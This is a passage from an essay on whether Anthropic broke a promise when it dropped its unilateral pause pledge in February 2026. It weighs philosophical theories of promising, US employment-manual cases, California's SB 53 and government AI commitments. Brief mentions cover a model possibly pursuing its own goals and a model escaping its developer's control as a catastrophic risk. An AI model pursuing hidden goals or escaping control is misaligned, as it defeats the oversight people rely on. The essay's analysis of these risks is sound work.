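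One of these aims also depends on outsiders' expectations. Karnofsky explains that a company would work hard to meet its stated standard because falling short would be embarrassing. That is true only if outsiders expected the company to meet it. But they might have expected only a serious effort, and a company could make one, fail, and carry on without a pause.

The last three conditions hold most clearly for people who read the policy and discussed it with Anthropic's staff, less clearly for people who saw a headline about it, and not at all for the great majority of the public, who had never heard of it. Anthropic may thus have promised a pause to some people and not others, although a pause would have protected everyone.

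If Anthropic did promise these people a pause, it renounced the promise before the time came to keep it, like the traveller who dismissed his courier in May. There is no clear case of the company carrying on when its own rules required it to stop. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold that would have required the company to show how it was addressing the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, though it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. Karnofsky also maintains that Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system.

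If Anthropic assured people only that it would follow the policy in force and change it openly, all six conditions are easily met, since every version sets out the procedure for changes. Anthropic also seems to have kept this promise, since it published the new text with an explanation and a record of the changes. The late tests of 2024 were breaches, but they were small and the company reported them itself. On this view, the February rewrite was not a breach. But a pledge to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it by following a procedure, and it is doubtful whether such a pledge can bind the company at all.

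Neither description quite fits the 2023 text, in which Anthropic also told readers what kind of changes to expect. Someone who took the revision clause seriously would have expected new levels and better tests, and would have thought Anthropic would drop the pledge to pause only in an emergency, after talks with governments. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed no emergency, and its comprehensive rewrite was hardly incremental.

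The 2023 text supports something close to a promise to pause, subject to refinement and emergencies. Anthropic said that it expected *most* changes to be incremental, and that wording leaves room for an exception. But Principle F concerns what the company intentionally led people to expect, and people do not usually expect the central sentence of a commitment to be among the exceptions. By 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the promise by adding the competitor clause, but that clause let it lower its requirements only if a competitor had already reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

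### The dispute of February 2026

Karnofsky published a long defence of version 3.0 on the day it came out. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts discussion among AI safety researchers, was among those who objected. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. The comparison suggests that Anthropic could not release itself from the policy.

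These conversations took place because Habryka believed that Anthropic had already gone back on an assurance not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Many of the employees disputed this. He says they told him that people might have said vague things about the frontier, but the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. At most they added that the company would revise the policy as it learned what worked. No one told him that the pause depended on other companies pausing too, and he argues that Anthropic could easily have written this condition into the policy if it had been the plan.

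Karnofsky replied that revision had always been part of the idea. METR, the nonprofit with which he had developed it, had suggested from the start including an escape clause in case less careful developers rushed ahead. He had seen other projects change until they were almost unrecognisable, and had expected the same here. He also rejected the complaint that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, saying he had begun arguing for the new version in February 2025 and it had taken a year. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself was clear and consistent, but objects to what other employees told him.

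Karnofsky conceded, however, that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast and committing to a unilateral pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He wished the first version had not given that impression so strongly.

This concession doesn't by itself establish that Anthropic made a promise. Principle F applies only if the company created the expectation on purpose. A company can also be responsible for a false impression because it was careless, but then only the weaker principles of due care and loss prevention apply, and Anthropic's public explanation might be nearly enough to satisfy them.

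Habryka's conversations bear on this, but they are difficult to weigh. Employees chatting about company policy usually speak only for themselves, and most of what these employees said is known only from Habryka's recollection. The one public example Karnofsky had come across was a statement by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had argued that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now says that he was describing where the lines were at the time, and never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. Critics find this unconvincing. If a dozen employees did independently describe the policy as binding, the most likely explanation is that the company told them it was or knowingly let them think so, and it benefited from their saying it.

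The company's own documents are better evidence. In them, Anthropic pledged to pause, chose the word "commit", called the pledge the policy's most notable feature and stressed that it was acting unilaterally. That looks like a deliberate assurance, whatever individual employees said later.

### Who relied on the pledge

One critic wrote that many people had relied on the commitment to pause and based career decisions on it. Karnofsky guessed that such claims were at least partly true, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He could not recall coming across such a case himself.

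His question matters most on the reliance account, because someone who claims a loss should be able to say what it was. On Scanlon's account, a disappointed expectation is enough, though specific cases would still help to show who had the expectation and where they got it.

The people most likely to have relied on the pledge are those who chose to work at Anthropic because they thought it would pause if necessary. Someone who turned down a job at a university or a rival company for this reason would have a strong claim. Nobody in the dispute identified such a person, but that is weak evidence that there are none, because anyone still working at Anthropic would find it awkward to come forward.

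Habryka described a much larger effect. He said that in 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between urging governments to slow it down directly and building a system in which dangerous test results would trigger precautions or a pause. He estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and money went into the second plan, though others thought he was overstating it. If he is even roughly right, some people may have relied on the companies by not campaigning for stricter laws, because they believed the companies would stop by themselves. But they would have been relying on a general approach that several companies and governments had adopted, and it is hard to say how much of that reliance depended on Anthropic's word.

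Many critics had never expected the pledge to hold. Some said they had seen the change coming, and they are unlikely to have relied much on the pledge.

The best-documented effect of the policy was inside the company. Karnofsky credits it with getting Anthropic to make its models far harder to misuse for weapons, which required researchers, engineers and sales staff to cooperate on work that many of them would not otherwise have put first. Anthropic's own staff therefore planned their work around the policy, but they seem to have lost little when Anthropic adopted version 3.0, because it kept the protections they had built.

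### Rivals as a special justification

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the unilateral pledge is that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argues that if one of them pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. A pause could then leave the world less safe.

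Karnofsky adds that he saw no way for Anthropic to meet the old requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the policy would then have required it to protect the models' weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky expected that in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

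If this is right, it is a much better reason to break a promise than a better invitation for Friday evening. Anthropic made the pledge to protect people from catastrophe, so if keeping it would make a catastrophe more likely, insisting on it would defeat its purpose. Similarly, if Nora has promised to drive Tom to hospital, but a road closure means an ambulance would get him there sooner, she should not insist on driving him.

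This is difficult to apply to Anthropic for several reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that a promise gives the promisor a reason to do what he promised and also an "exclusionary reason" to disregard most of the considerations against it. When Nora promises the lift, she undertakes not to weigh it up again on Friday against the traffic and the television. Pressure from competitors is the most obvious consideration that a pledge to pause would be meant to exclude, since a company has no need to bind itself to pause if pausing would not put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had also foreseen this pressure. It had written about a race to the bottom in 2023, and had described the kind of reckless rival that would justify loosening its rules.

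Raz allows that some reasons are not excluded, and preventing a catastrophe is a good candidate. But a special justification has to hold in the promisor's actual situation, and the danger Anthropic describes, in its own words, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky also believes that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances. He objects that nobody can reliably define those circumstances in advance, so a company that commits itself may have to do something that helps no one. This is a good argument against making such a promise but a weaker one for breaking it, because the promisor has to show that keeping the promise would be harmful, and the promisee was relying on the promisor to bear the uncertainty about that.

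Karnofsky does mention a harm that had already begun. Because admitting that a model was dangerous could force the company to stop, its staff were under constant pressure to find that the model was not dangerous or that its safeguards were sufficient. He thinks this distorted their judgement and diverted effort from more useful work. The harm is real, and people outside the company have reason to want honest risk assessments. But it comes from the company's own reluctance to pause, and reluctance to keep a promise does not usually excuse breaking it.

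Anthropic could also have taken the less drastic course of keeping the pledge and using its competitor clause when a rival actually went ahead without safeguards. Karnofsky considered this and thought it would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred an early change partly because teams needed to know which safety work to put first. That is a reasonable management preference, but it makes it harder to claim that Anthropic had no choice.

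Anthropic itself judged that its pledge had become harmful, and it stood to gain commercially from that judgement. In the hospital example, Nora can phone Tom and ask whether he would rather take the ambulance. If the pledge was for the public's benefit, Anthropic is arguing that the public is better off without it, but nobody asked the public. The board's approval and the trust's advice do not replace the public's consent, since both bodies are part of the company's own governance. The 2023 clause would at least have required Anthropic to consult governments before loosening its rules in an emergency.

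Even with a valid justification, Anthropic would have to make amends, just as Nora would still owe Tom a phone call. Explaining the change early was part of this. The new policy also sets conditions for using the competitive argument. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish its comparison with competitors and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve it.

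### Why anyone would expect a pause

The circularity objection to the reliance account also applies to Scanlon's Principle F, with Tom's expectation in place of his reliance. Kolodny and Wallace raised this objection, and the Anthropic case illustrates it well.

A theorist could avoid this problem by saying that society has a practice of promising and that Tom expects Nora to come because people generally follow its rules. Scanlon cannot easily say this, because he wants to explain the obligation without relying on a practice. Kolodny and Wallace conclude that the explanation needs the practice, so their hybrid theory combines it with Scanlon's kind of account.

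Abraham Roth offers another way out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Tom intends to go for a walk this evening, he believes that he will go, and he doesn't need evidence for this belief as he would to predict a stranger's walk. Roth suggests that someone who accepts a promise forms an intention that the promisor do what she has promised. When Tom accepts Nora's offer, he comes to intend that she drive him, and so he expects that she will. He doesn't first have to establish that she has an obligation, so the reasoning isn't circular.

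Roth's reply depends on a disputed view of intention, since it is not obvious how Tom can intend something that is up to Nora. The reply works best where the promisee helps settle what will happen. Tom accepted Nora's offer, can release her from the promise, and will be waiting outside with his suitcase. A new employee who joins Anthropic on the understanding that it will pause if necessary may be in a similar position. It is much less plausible that a stranger who downloads the policy intends that Anthropic pause. He is predicting what the company will do, and he needs evidence for that prediction.

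Anthropic did give readers some evidence that it would pause. It had told them that it would prepare its finances for a pause, give an officer the job of enforcing the policy and create a way for staff to report breaches. A reader could take these plans as signs that the company would probably stop, without assuming that it was already obliged to. This would break the circle much as Tom's knowledge that Nora likes him would. But the evidence is weakest when the pledge matters most, when a pause would cost billions and a competitor is close behind. A reader who sets the promise aside then has little reason to expect any company to stop. Readers who trusted Anthropic to pause even then did so largely because it had said "commit", and the word reassured them only because people who use it generally accept that they are bound. That fits Kolodny and Wallace's view better than Scanlon's.

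### The sceptic's complaint

Scanlon himself discusses the Profligate Pal, a friend who has made and broken so many promises that his latest one creates no expectation that he will keep it. Nora is in the same position when Tom doesn't believe her and quietly books a taxi. The friend's promise doesn't meet the conditions of Principle F, yet it seems wrong to conclude that he may break it freely because he has broken all the others.

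A similar case arose in 2026. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. Habryka recalls him predicting in front of Anthropic staff in 2024 that it would not hold. If so, Anthropic had good reason to believe that it had not assured him, and the third condition fails. Under Principle F, the company then owed Yudkowsky no pause, though it may have owed one to someone else present who trusted the policy more.

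Scanlon's defenders could accept this result, since Yudkowsky can still criticise Anthropic for wronging the people who did believe it, as a neighbour can criticise Nora for letting Tom down. They could also say that the Profligate Pal should not benefit from disbelief that he caused. This answer fits Habryka, who thought that Anthropic had already gone back on its word about the frontier. It fits less well if the sceptic distrusts every company that has a commercial reason to break its word, because then Anthropic did not cause his disbelief. The normative power account avoids the problem because it does not require the promisee to believe the promisor, but its defenders would have to show that Anthropic addressed its pledge to the sceptic and that he accepted it.

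After February 2026 more people will read Anthropic's pledges as Yudkowsky did. One critic asked the company to write "intend" instead of "commit", and Anthropic has gone some way towards this in its Roadmap. Readers who believe the Roadmap will expect the company to try to reach its goals and to report honestly when it misses them. If Anthropic assures them that it will do these things, Principle F requires it to do them.

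## Policies that a company may rewrite: employment manuals and California's frontier AI law

Anthropic has reserved the right to revise its scaling policy since the first version, and companies usually keep the same right over documents they write for themselves. It is not obvious that a pledge obliges its author to do anything if the author can change it. Hobbes gave the classic argument that it does not.

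### Whoever can bind can release

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a sovereign doesn't have to obey his own laws, because he can repeal any law he finds troublesome, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. For the same reason, he thinks a promise to oneself isn't binding, since "he that can bind, can release" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Suppose Nora promises herself that she will go running every Sunday. A promisee can release a promisor, and Nora is both. She can therefore release herself whenever she would rather stay in bed, so the promise does not restrain her.

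Philosophers who believe in promises to oneself have to reject some step of this argument. According to the Encyclopedia's survey of the debate, Alida Liberman rejects the rule that a promisee can always release the promisor, and holds that people cannot revoke some commitments to themselves, such as vows. Allen Habib and Janis Schaab keep the rule and try to show that Hobbes's conclusion does not follow. Having the power to release oneself is different from using it, which helps their case. If Nora forgets about her run, she has not released herself, so she has broken her promise.

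Connie Rosati treats promises to oneself as the central kind of promise, because a person who makes one exercises authority over herself. Jorah Dannenberg thinks such promises protect the choices we value against time and temptation. They could do this even if Nora can release herself, as long as she finds it harder to revoke a promise than to skip a run.

Anthropic has defended its revision clause in a similar way. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a company spokesperson rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can update the policy at any time, explaining that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose a change before it reaches the board and the trust. Karnofsky, who spent a year getting version 3.0 through, says he would like some friction in future revisions, though less than he faced.

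This procedure restrains the chief executive, who cannot change the policy alone. It restrains the company much less, because the board is part of the company and only has to consult the trust. The company can still change the policy by following the procedure.

Hobbes's argument about promises to oneself also applies to a company that keeps an unlimited right to cancel its pledges to others, because the company then holds the power of release that normally belongs to the promisee. Habryka made this argument against Anthropic in a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that if the company could change its pledge to pause at any time, it had not committed itself to pausing.

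He illustrated the point with a user who asks whether a website might pass his private messages to third parties. The operator says the privacy policy rules this out, but a week later he uses a clause that lets him change the policy and passes on all the messages. The user's obvious complaint is strong partly because he wrote the messages under the old policy. If the operator had warned him and changed the rule only for new messages, the user could have stopped writing. The example shows that a right to revise a policy does not include a right to revise it retroactively, but it is less clear that the operator had promised never to change it.

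thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka as saying that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. A company that had committed itself to nothing had no promise to break, so his two claims fit together only if the promise lay in what Anthropic's staff told people about the policy, as well as in its text.

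### The power to create a duty

Of the five accounts, the normative power account is the closest to Hobbes's thinking, because it treats promising as an exercise of authority. Joseph Raz, who developed the account, defines a normative power as an ability to change people's duties or rights by an act intended to change them, where people have the ability because it is valuable for them to have it. Signing a will is an exercise of a legal power because people do it to change who will own their property. Moving house also changes some of people's legal duties, but they rarely move for that reason.

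Raz thinks the power to promise is valuable because it gives people more control over their lives. Someone who decides to write a symphony closes off some options to open up another. Promises do something similar between people, letting them cooperate and depend on one another. He adds that the power needs a somewhat different justification when an institution holds it. A company has no life of its own to control, so a defender might instead point to how employees, customers and officials benefit from being able to hold it to its word.

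Raz's version of the account includes exclusionary reasons, which would have been reasons for Anthropic to disregard pressure from competitors. They come from the promise itself rather than the merits of the promised act, so Nora would acquire them even if she only promised to lend Tom a ladder.

David Owens argues that people often want authority over what others do, and want it for its own sake, not only because it makes others easier to predict. He calls this the authority interest. If Nora promises Tom a lift, he gains the right to require her to drive him, which is worth something to him even if he already knew she would be going that way. H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in 1955, writing of the promisee's "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in a specific matter.

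Seana Shiffrin bases the power to promise on relationships. She argues that people must be able to make binding promises to each other to conduct special relationships in a morally good way, with equal respect. This argument is hard to extend to a company and the strangers who read its website. It may apply better to a company and the employees who have built their careers on what it told them.

Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, doubts that people have the power to bind themselves by promising apart from social rules. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, he begins with powers that nobody disputes. People can leave their property by will because a statute allows it, and a dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules allow it. Even if it would be better for a committee of professors to have the dean's power, that doesn't give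 it to them. Raz, however, concludes that people can bind themselves without any social rules because it is desirable that they should be able to. Murphy objects that this treats morality like legislation, because it assumes that a rule is already in force if a sensible legislator would enact it.

Murphy also points out that if being desirable were enough for a power to exist, governments might have moral authority over their subjects simply because people would then obey the law more often. Social rules easily explain the other powers that philosophers mention, such as giving orders to soldiers, making gifts and accepting invitations. Promising would be the only clear case of a power that exists without such rules, which he finds suspicious.

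He admits that his own view has a drawback. Like Hume, he traces the duty to keep promises to the value of the social practice, so he has to deny that Nora owes the lift to Tom in particular. Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, offers a useful explanation of why the two sides disagree. On the practice and expectation accounts, the duty to keep promises protects something people already have, such as a useful custom or another person's trust. For Raz, Owens and Shiffrin, the duty gives people something valuable that they could not get without it. Zhang argues that this second approach has difficulty with promises that it would be wrong to keep. If Nora promises to drive a getaway car, it is awkward to say that the robbers have gained the right to decide whether she drives.

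### What the company keeps for itself

On Owens's version of the account, a revision clause can settle the matter. Suppose Nora tells Tom that she will drive him on Friday but may change her mind, and on Thursday night she changes it. Tom cannot insist on the lift, because Nora told him that she was keeping the right to decide whether to drive. Even his complete confidence in her would not give him that right, because having it does not depend on whether he believes her.

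A company that publishes a pledge but keeps an unlimited right to rewrite it gives its readers no authority over what it will do. If Anthropic kept the right to decide whether to pause, nobody else acquired that right, however strongly the 2023 policy led them to expect a pause. On Scanlon's account, the expectation itself matters, and people can still hold it despite a clause that they reasonably took to cover only small changes.

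The authority to change a promise can be divided, however. Nora could tell Tom that she may change her mind but will phone him by noon on Thursday if she does. Tom then has no right to the lift, but he has a right to the phone call, and only he can excuse her from making it. A company can do the same with a pledge to pause. If it may change the pledge whenever it likes without telling anyone, readers gain no rights. If it has to publish the change before acting on it, they gain a right to a warning. If it may drop the pledge only in an emergency, they gain a right to a pause in every other case.

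The 2023 policy falls between giving a right to a warning and giving a right to a pause. Anthropic wrote that it *expected* most changes to be incremental, and stating an expectation does not transfer authority to anyone else. Owens's version of the account is therefore more favorable to Anthropic than Scanlon's.

Raz's version may leave readers with more, because a revision clause need not bring back every reason that the promise excluded. A company can reserve the right to revise its policy as the science improves and still commit not to revise it merely because following it has become expensive. Anthropic could reply that its clause didn't list acceptable reasons. But a pledge that the company may drop for any reason would exclude nothing, and on Raz's account it would be hard to call that a promise.

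### Illusory promises

Courts have long dealt with promises of this kind. Lawyers call a promise illusory if its terms leave the promisor free to do as he pleases. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor persuaded his debtor's wife to guarantee the debt. In return, he said he would not ask for the money until he wanted it. He waited about two years and then sued her. New York's highest court found for the wife because the creditor had given her nothing in exchange for her guarantee. Although he did wait, he had never promised to, and he could have demanded the money the next day.

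If a company has followed a policy for years while free to revise it, its record may be a good reason to predict that it will keep following the policy, but the record does not show that the company was obliged to.

Judges are often reluctant to conclude that a business agreement contained no promise, and they can avoid doing so by reading a limit into a clause that lets one party back out. In *Sylvan Crest Sand & Gravel v. United States* (1945), the government had ordered crushed rock for an airport and reserved the right to cancel at any time. It never took the rock, and when the supplier sued, the government argued that it had promised nothing. A federal appeals court held that the clause required the government either to take the rock or to give notice of cancellation within a reasonable time.

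### The engineer and the manual

Richard Woolley joined the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in New Jersey in 1969 as head of an engineering section. He had no written contract, but soon after starting he received the company's personnel manual, which described the grounds and procedures for dismissing staff. In 1978 he wrote a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings. His managers then told him they had lost confidence in him and asked him to resign. When he refused, the company dismissed him. Woolley sued, arguing that the manual allowed it to dismiss him only for good cause. The company relied on the usual American rule of employment at will, under which an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none.

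The lower courts sided with the company, but in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985) the Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed. It held that a manual could be an offer, which employees accepted by continuing to work when they were free to leave. Woolley did not have to prove that he personally had relied on the manual. The court presumed that employees had relied on it, because the company had distributed it to a large workforce and stood to gain from loyal staff who believed in it. The court thought it unfair to let an employer encourage employees to believe in a manual and then disown it.

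The court also told employers that they could avoid the problem by stating clearly and prominently in the manual that it contained no promises and that they could still dismiss anyone at will. It called this a matter of "basic honesty", and such disclaimers have since become common in American manuals. Habryka similarly said that Anthropic's employees should have told people that the policy committed the company to nothing and that the company kept the full right to change it.

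Anthropic said in its policy that it might revise its commitments, whereas an employer that uses a disclaimer of this kind says that it has made none. Still, Woolley had a legal claim because he gave his employer his work and the manual was about his own job, while most readers of a safety policy give the company nothing in return. The moral part of the court's reasoning applies to them more easily than the legal part, because a company can benefit from their belief in its promises even if they never work for it.

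### Pacific Bell's managers

Woolley's employer denied that its manual contained any promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California decided how an employer can end a policy that has become part of its employees' contracts. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell had told its managers that if their jobs disappeared, it would retrain them and move them to other management posts, as long as they met its expectations. It said it would keep the policy unless a change materially affected its ability to achieve its business plan. In January 1990 it warned them that industry conditions might force it to end the policy. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April because it wanted more flexibility to compete. Managers who stayed received better pension benefits.

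Sixty managers who had stayed and were later laid off sued the company. The federal judges hearing the case asked the California court whether an employer could end such a policy even though the condition it had set for ending it had not occurred. Four of the California court's seven judges said it could, if the condition left the policy's duration indefinite. The employer also had to keep the policy for a reasonable time before ending it, give reasonable notice, and not take away vested benefits, meaning those that employees had already earned. The majority held that the managers had accepted the new terms by continuing to work after the notice.

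The managers had argued that the policy would be illusory if Pacific Bell could end it in this way. The majority agreed that a contract is unenforceable if one side has an unlimited right to change or end it. But Pacific Bell's right had limits, such as fairness and notice, and the company had to follow the policy while it lasted.

Chief Justice Ronald George, writing for the three dissenters, would have held Pacific Bell to its condition for ending the policy, because the company had chosen that condition and its managers had worked on those terms.

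Anthropic's critics argue much as he did. They point out that the 2023 policy referred to emergencies and that the company claimed none in 2026. Its defenders can argue as the majority did, since the policy had no fixed term, it had been in force for 29 months, and there is no clear evidence that a pause was already required. Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months' notice, whereas Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Even so, people who had counted on a pause may have learned of the change before they would have needed one.

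Pacific Bell's managers had also had nearly six years of job security by the time the policy ended. It is harder to say what people got from a pledge to pause that the company never had to carry out. If a fire insurer cancels a customer's policy after two years without a fire, she was still covered for those years, because the insurer would have paid if her house had burned down. But if the insurer could cancel at the first sign of a fire, she was never really covered. Likewise, Anthropic's pledge was worth something while it lasted only if the company would have paused had its tests required it. It dropped the pledge partly because its leaders thought that its models might cross the next thresholds within two years. Critics can reasonably say that the company withdrew the pledge because it might soon have had to pause, and defenders that it gave notice before it had to.

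### California's frontier AI law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, has since given safety policies a legal status that their readers could not give them. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

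Such a developer has to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. A model could do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. But the developer decides how strict to be, and these provisions don't require it to promise a pause.

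California's frontier AI law lets a developer revise its framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one, and it does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework. It allows changes like Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which the company published with its reasons.

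The 30 days appear to run from the change, so the law on its own may let a developer change its framework first and tell the public afterwards. Anthropic accepted a stricter duty of notice in 2023, when it committed to publishing changes before acting on them. However, the framework must cover how the developer updates it. If a developer commits there to publishing every change before acting on it, the duty to comply with the framework arguably makes that a legal obligation.

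The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for large frontier developers.

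The part of the law about frameworks gives no right to sue to someone who merely read the policy and believed it. The law does protect covered employees from retaliation if they report to the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law, and an employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover legal fees. So although a developer now has a legal duty to follow its policy, it does not owe this duty to the policy's readers in the way that Nora owes Tom his lift. Readers cannot release the developer from the duty, and they have no claim of their own if the developer breaks it.

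One danger is that developers will respond as employers did to *Woolley*, by writing less into their policies. A developer that commits to pausing risks a penalty if it carries on, so it is much safer setting itself only the goal of reducing risk. In effect, the law lets developers release themselves from a demanding policy, but they cannot safely ignore it while it remains on their websites. Under the same rules, Nora could give up her Sunday runs whenever she liked, but she could not skip one while her promise stood, and she would have to explain within 30 days why she had given them up.

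### Duties that survive a revision clause

A company that may rewrite its pledge can still have duties to follow the policy until it changes it, use the procedure it announced, warn people of the change, and avoid changing the policy in bad faith. It would be acting in bad faith if, for example, it published a strict policy to attract staff while already planning to drop it. The five accounts support these duties to different degrees.

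| Duty | Expectation | Reliance | Practice | Normative power | Joint commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the policy until it changes | Yes | Yes, towards people who planned around it | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards the other parties |
| Use the announced procedure | Yes, if people were counting on it | Rarely | Yes, if custom requires it | Yes | Yes, towards the other parties |
| Give notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, if custom requires it | Only if the company promised it | Yes, towards the other parties |
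| Avoid bad faith | Yes | Only if someone loses by it | Yes | Raz: yes; Owens: only if the clause limits the reasons for change | Yes, towards the other parties |

The expectation account covers bad faith most directly because it rests on the duty not to manipulate people unfairly. A company that publishes a pledge it already plans to drop manipulates its readers, even if it later follows its revision procedure.

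On the reliance account, the important duty is to give notice. A company that makes a revisable pledge invites people to plan around it until further notice, so it has to tell them about a change in time to adjust their plans. Hardly anyone plans around the board's approval of a change, so a company that skipped that approval but warned everyone would seldom cause a loss.

On the practice account, the duties depend on which rules people accept, and the law is evidence of that. The rule in *Asmus* suggests that employers and employees have come to accept changes made with fair warning. SB 53 may help establish a similar custom for safety policies, so that in a few years a developer that changes its policy without giving reasons will be breaking a custom as well as a statute.

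On the normative power account, readers have only the authority that the company gave them, so this account offers the least support for a right to notice of changes. If Nora says that she may change her mind and doesn't mention a phone call, Tom has no authority over whether she phones him. Someone who holds this account can still say that she should phone, but only on the basis of ordinary consideration for Tom or Scanlon's principle of loss prevention.

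On Gilbert's account, neither side can end a joint commitment alone, but the plan they commit to can include a revision clause. Nora and Tom can agree that she will drive him unless she finds by Thursday that she has to work, and if she then cancels for that reason, she is carrying out the plan. Each party also has to do what it can to help the plan succeed, so Nora may not volunteer for extra work to get out of driving. But Gilbert also requires that both sides have openly expressed their readiness to commit themselves, and that each knows the other has done so. An employee who discussed the policy with Anthropic before taking a job there might meet these conditions, but someone who only read it on the company's website would not.

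## Commitments made to governments in Washington and Seoul

Most readers of a company's safety policy never tell the company that they accept it, but governments have accepted pledges openly. In 2023 and 2024, officials in Washington, London and Seoul asked AI companies for safety commitments, then announced the commitments publicly. These should be the safety pledges most likely to resemble Nora's promise to Tom.

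### What the companies undertook

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them in full. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders look for dangerous weaknesses in their models, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect model weights, and to reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, to publish a report on each significant new model, to study harms such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

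Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Under the July 2023 text, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a series of improved models without having to report on any of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, extended these commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

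On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable and explaining how it would stay below that level. If it could not do so, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

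| | Washington, July 2023 | Washington, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 more | 16 at first |
| Models covered | More powerful than the industry's best | More powerful than the company's own best | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | The same | No end date |
| Revision clause | None | None | Approaches may change if the company publishes its reasons |

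Many of the companies produced the frameworks they had pledged in Seoul. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had issued frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own.

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026. The Seoul revision clause covers the companies' "approaches", including the refusal to build a model whose risks they cannot control. Read literally, it allowed Anthropic to change its approach as long as it explained why, which it did. But the clause does not cover the agreed outcome, that companies manage their risks effectively, and critics can argue that a company abandons this outcome if it goes ahead without adequate safeguards because its rivals are doing so. Anthropic could also have asked the British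 and South Korean governments to release it from its commitments, but it had no obvious way of asking the readers of its own policy.

### What the governments gave

Governments gave the companies little in return for signing. The White House offered no money or legal protection. It called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary, so the companies could not claim that signing had exempted them from regulation.

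The companies got publicity, and perhaps something more useful. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien note that the government had already briefed leading laboratories on threats to their cybersecurity. They also suggest that the White House's endorsement might ease worries that antitrust law would prevent competitors from cooperating on safety. They could not tell whether the commitments would lead to regulation or hinder it. If the commitments delayed regulation, that also benefited the companies, though no official had promised it.

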